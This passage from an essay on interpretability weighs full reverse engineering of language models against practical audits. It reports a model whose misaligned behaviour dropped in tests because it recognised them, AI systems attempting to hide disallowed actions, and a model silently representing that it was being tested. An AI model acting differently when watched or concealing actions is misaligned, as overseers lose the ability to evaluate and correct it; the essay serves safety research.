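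Other researchers accept that a model may be mostly a bag of narrow heuristics but still think people could understand it fully with help from AI. An AI system could find and label each heuristic, and a person would need to read only the few that matter for a given output. Labeling every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take one person about 38 years of full-time work at ten minutes per neuron, but many AI agents could share the job. Cammarata likewise proposes running experiments on a model's neurons and circuits at the scale that AI agents allow.

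The usual objection is that simple parts do not guarantee an understandable whole. A logic gate is easy to understand, but a list of all the gates in a processor doesn't explain the software it runs. Any computation also breaks down into simple rules if the list can be long enough, so the claim needs limits to be testable, such as a maximum number of rules that each rule may depend on. Labeling errors are a further problem. If 1 percent of the 954,000 sentences in the earlier estimate were wrong, a reader would have about 9,500 false statements without knowing which they were.

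Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that ambitious reverse engineering could work with more time and investment. They call it "one bet among several" and want to judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks, not by approximation error. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, more bluntly describes the most ambitious version of the field as probably dead.

The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had fallen to 0 percent, partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers computed a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The measured rate rose to about 8 percent. They found the problem without explaining most of the model. However, the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested,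 so the true rate may not have been 8 percent, and other problems may have remained.

Anthropic's interpretability team gave similar reasons for its change of direction in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team increasingly has to investigate real incidents, including AI systems' attempts to hide disallowed actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable check. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

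Natural language autoencoders don't require a full explanation of the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. They used the method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Such a description can reveal what an activation represents, but it doesn't identify the components that produced the activation, so it can't be used to count them.
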